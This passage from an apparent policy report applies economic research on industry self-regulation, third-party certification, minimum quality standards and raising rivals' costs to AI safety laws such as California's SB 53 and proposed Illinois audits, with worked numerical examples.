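A later working paper deals better with the problem that members chose to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, studied 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and predicted each company's membership from the circumstances of its other plants. Political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey, for example, might lead Dow to join, but would not by itself clean up a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant then became cleaner, the code would be the more likely cause. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction in pollution on average. In several versions of the test, membership raised toxic air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%, about as much as the average plant cut in a year.

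The code has a better record on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's separate study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, covers accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital, and its results favour the code. A company has its own reasons to prevent explosions, because they destroy its equipment and stop production, so other members' advice on avoiding them is worth following. It saves much less by cutting emissions that drift over its neighbours. If the same holds for AI, sharing good practice should work best against failures that hurt the developer itself, such as the theft of its models.

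### What outside certification added

King and Lenox concluded that such codes probably need penalties imposed by outsiders who know enough to judge. They pointed to the American nuclear industry, whose own safety institute inspects power stations. The institute has twice passed its findings to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The chemical association had no such regulator behind its code, but it eventually required members to be certified by independent auditors. It announced the requirement in 2002, launched certification in 2005 and gave every member until the end of 2007 to complete the first audits.

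*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), a preliminary draft, compared members' plants with other chemical plants from 1995 to 2010. It estimated the effect of certification as the difference between the two groups' changes in emissions after 2005. The estimate pointed towards a small reduction but was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

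This is bad news for supporters of the Illinois audits. The obvious explanation is that the chemical auditors certified that a company had a management system and was working on its goals, but did not check whether it had reached any particular level of emissions. The Illinois audits will have the same limitation. The chemical industry's experience is not evidence against audits that use a fixed standard, such as the baselines proposed in California.

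The law also came to copy the code's voluntary practices. Government rules covered 13% of the activities in the code in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Vidovic and colleagues report that companies then began to distance themselves from the code because it no longer made them stand out. The association responded partly by adding certification, so copying the code into law led to a new practice rather than locking in the old ones. However, certification did not measurably reduce pollution.

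### Two firms that compete on quality

*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) showed that when the law forces the laggard to improve, the leader may improve as well to stay ahead. The formula at the start of the report, max(0, *F* − *p*), can therefore be wrong for a firm already above the floor, because it gives the floor no effect on that firm.

His model has two firms. Each first chooses the quality of its product and pays for it in advance, like a research budget that does not depend on sales. Then, knowing both qualities, the firms set prices. If the products were equally good, customers would buy the cheaper one, and the firms would undercut each other until neither made any money. So one firm chooses high quality and the other low, and they serve different customers.

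Liao (2008), in *A Note on Market Coverage in Vertical Differentiation Models with Fixed Costs*, gives the formulas for a simple version. Quality *s* costs *s*²/2. Each buyer has a taste for quality, *t*, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and gains *ts* minus the price. Buyers choose the product that gives them more, or buy nothing if both would leave them worse off. Let *H* be the leader's quality and *L* the laggard's. The prices are then

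leader: 2*H*(*H* − *L*) ÷ (4*H* − *L*)

laggard: *L*(*H* − *L*) ÷ (4*H* − *L*)

Both prices have the gap *H* − *L* as a factor, so they shrink towards zero as the products become more alike. A firm's profit is its price times its share of buyers, minus *s*²/2.

Without a rule, each firm picks the quality that earns it the most given the other's choice, which is 0.2533 for the leader and 0.0482 for the laggard. This agrees with Liao's report that *Endogenous Quality Choice* (Motta, 1993) found the leader's quality to be 5.2512 times the laggard's.

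Now suppose that the law sets a floor of 0.08. The leader is already at three times that level, but the laggard has to move up to it. The leader's best answer is the *H* that solves

4(4*H*² − 3*HL* + 2*L*²) = (4*H* − *L*)³

With *L* = 0.08, this gives *H* = 0.2596, where both sides come to about 0.88.

| | No rule | Floor of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's quality | 0.2533 | 0.2596 |
| Laggard's quality | 0.0482 | 0.0800 |
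| Leader's price | 0.1077 | 0.0973 |
| Laggard's price | 0.0103 | 0.0150 |
| Share of people who buy | 79% | 81% |
| Leader's profit | 0.0244 | 0.0190 |
| Laggard's profit | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |

The laggard's quality rises by two-thirds and the leader's by 2.5%. The leader tries to restore the old gap but only partly succeeds, because quality gets more expensive to add the higher it goes. The narrower gap makes the firms compete harder. The leader cuts its price by 10%, while the laggard charges more in total but less per unit of quality, which leaves every buyer better off and both firms worse off.

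*The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (Garella, 2003) reports that Ronnen also found a mild floor can help the laggard. In this example, the laggard gains only if the floor is below about 0.0485, less than 1% above the quality it chose for itself.

The leader's improvement is small and depends on the assumptions. In Garella's own model, which adds brand loyalty (some buyers prefer one firm's product whatever its quality), the leader responds to a floor by lowering its quality. If loyalty is fairly strong and quality costs the laggard twice as much as the leader (*t* = 1 and *α* = 2 in his notation), the leader chooses a quality of 0.356 and the laggard 0.156 when there is no rule. With a floor of 0.25, the leader drops to 0.344, because the improved laggard leaves it fewer customers to win through higher quality. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*,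 found that a mild floor reduces total welfare if firms compete by choosing how much to produce instead of what to charge.

Either response could occur in AI. Businesses easily switch to a cheaper or better model, which favours Ronnen's version, but many people stay with the chatbot they know.

### Rules that raise rivals' costs

In Ronnen's model, a minimum standard lowers the leader's profits even if the leader already meets it, so the leader should oppose the law. Yet Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois audits. An older theory easily explains this support.

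In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued that a dominant firm can profit by raising its competitors' costs. This is safer than driving them out with low prices, because the firm does not have to lose money first and gains even if its competitors survive. One of their examples is a compulsory product standard, which may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

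They assume one large firm and many small ones that follow its price. A rule raises the small firms' cost of producing one more unit by ΔMC and the large firm's average cost by ΔAC. The large firm gains if

ΔMC ÷ (1 + *ε* ÷ ((1 − *σ*) × *η*)) > ΔAC

where *σ* is its market share, *ε* measures how strongly buyers react to price and *η* how strongly the small firms' output does. The left side is the amount by which the market price rises if the large firm keeps its output the same. Suppose that it has 60% of the market, that a 10% price rise puts off 5% of buyers (*ε* = 0.5), and that the same rise leads the small firms to produce 20% more (*η* = 2). The divisor is then 1.625. If the rule costs the small firms an extra $1 per unit, the price rises by about 62 cents. A leader that already complies has no new costs and keeps nearly all of that.

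The theory fits SB 53 poorly. A safety framework costs the same however many people use the model, so it adds almost nothing to the cost of serving one more customer (ΔMC is close to zero). A filter that checks every request would raise that cost, but SB 53 does not require one. The law also exempts small developers from its most demanding duties. A leader that wanted to burden small competitors would be unlikely to ask for that exemption, although the law does cover large rivals such as xAI and Meta.

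Fixed costs can still hurt competitors if they are high enough to drive some out of the market, and the two theories overlap here. In the example above, a floor of about 0.096, twice the laggard's original quality, would leave the laggard with no profit. Just below that floor, the leader earns about 0.016, compared with 0.0244 without a rule. If the floor is slightly higher and the laggard leaves, the leader has the market to itself, can lower its quality to 0.25, and earns 0.031. So the leader might oppose a moderate floor but support a severe one. *Minimum Quality Standards and Predatory Behaviour* (Lambertini and Scarpa, 1999) shows more formally that a quality floor can make predatory behaviour possible.

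A leader can also try to influence how strict the rule will be. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Quality Leadership when Regulatory Standards are Forthcoming*, found that if the leader can commit to a level of quality before the government acts, the government chooses a weaker standard and society is worse off. A strict standard is useful partly because it pushes the leader to raise its quality, and a leader that has already fixed its quality will not move. Leading AI developers published their frameworks before legislators wrote the laws, but they kept the right to revise those frameworks and have used it often. They were therefore not committed in the sense the model requires.

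### What would tell the two theories apart

| After the rule | If Ronnen is right | If the leader is raising rivals' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's quality | Rises | Has no reason to change |
| Price for a given quality | Falls | Usually rises |
| Rivals | Improve | Shrink or leave |
| Number of buyers | Rises | Usually falls |
| Leader's profit | Falls | Rises |

The table omits leading companies' support for a law because that support has too many possible causes, from conviction to fear of a stricter law.

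In most industries, profits would be the best evidence. Researchers could look at how the leader's share price moved on the day a law unexpectedly passed or failed. This works badly in AI because Anthropic and OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when Newsom signed SB 53, and Google and Meta earn most of their money from other businesses. The prices developers charge are not much help either, because they have been falling quickly for technical reasons, which would hide any effect of the law.

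SB 53 has been a poor test of what both theories predict about the leaders' safety practice and their rivals. Ronnen's process begins with the laggard catching up, but the law led xAI to improve only a little. Anthropic then weakened many more commitments than it strengthened, while Google DeepMind did the opposite on a smaller scale. No developer is known to have left the market because of SB 53.

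The Illinois audits should be more informative, since they will be expensive and force several companies to do something new. If Anthropic responds by adding checks that the law does not require, that would support Ronnen's theory. If smaller covered developers sell to larger ones or withdraw from the state, and the leaders raise their prices, that would favor the other theory.

### Where the comparisons fail

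EPA can apply the 12% rule because it can measure kilograms per tonne and rank the plants. Nobody can rank AI developers by the risk they actually pose. The nearest substitute is SaferAI's scores for written frameworks. With only twelve frameworks, the rule would use the best five. Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta and Google DeepMind average

(34 + 33 + 24 + 21 + 20) ÷ 5 = 26.4%

so the best five average at least that, compared with a median of 18% and xAI's 16%. A limit at this level would bind most of the twelve, including Meta and Google DeepMind. But a company could reach it by writing a better document, which no chemical plant can do with its emissions.

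There are also very few frontier developers. If a law covers only seven companies, the average of the best five is not a demanding standard, because those five are most of the industry. In the invented example of firms at 8, 7 and 3, averaging all three gives 6, which is below both of the better firms. Legislators would do better to use the rule for new plants and require whatever the single best company does, at least for practices that other companies can afford.

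The Clean Air Act lets EPA prescribe equipment, working practices or operator training when it cannot practicably measure pollution. For example, Congress told EPA to consider rules on sealing and cleaning the doors of ovens that turn coal into coke. An AI law could likewise require specific practices that the best developers already follow, such as trials that measure how much a model helps participants with dangerous biology. But required practices can go out of date. Reviewing them every eight years may be acceptable for oven doors, but it may be too slow for AI, where the first safety framework is only three years old.

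Pollution also gives regulators new data every year. King and Lenox chose to study emissions partly because accidents are so rare that they reveal little about any one company. The AI laws address catastrophes that have never happened, so a developer could be careless for years without any visible result.

The most serious difference is that Ronnen's leader improves because its customers will pay for quality, while AI customers will pay for only some kinds of safety. A bank will pay for a model that hackers can't easily hijack, because the bank would suffer the loss. But the filters that stop a stranger from getting help with a biological weapon protect people who are not customers, and some customers find them a nuisance.

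If buyers pay nothing for this kind of safety, then in the model it brings in no revenue and still costs *s*²/2, so both firms choose zero without a law and exactly the floor with one. The leader has no reason to stay ahead. Ronnen notes that benefits to third parties strengthen the case for a minimum standard, and that remains true here, since without one there would be no safety at all. But the level of safety then depends entirely on how high the floor is.

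In practice, though, several AI developers adopted safeguards before any law required them, out of conviction or for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity. Customers may also care about safety but be unable to judge it. *Minimum Quality Standards and consumers' information* (Garella and Petrakis, 2004) found that a minimum standard can help in that situation, because it changes what buyers believe about the products and so makes investing in quality more profitable. For this to work in AI, buyers would have to believe that somebody enforces the standard.
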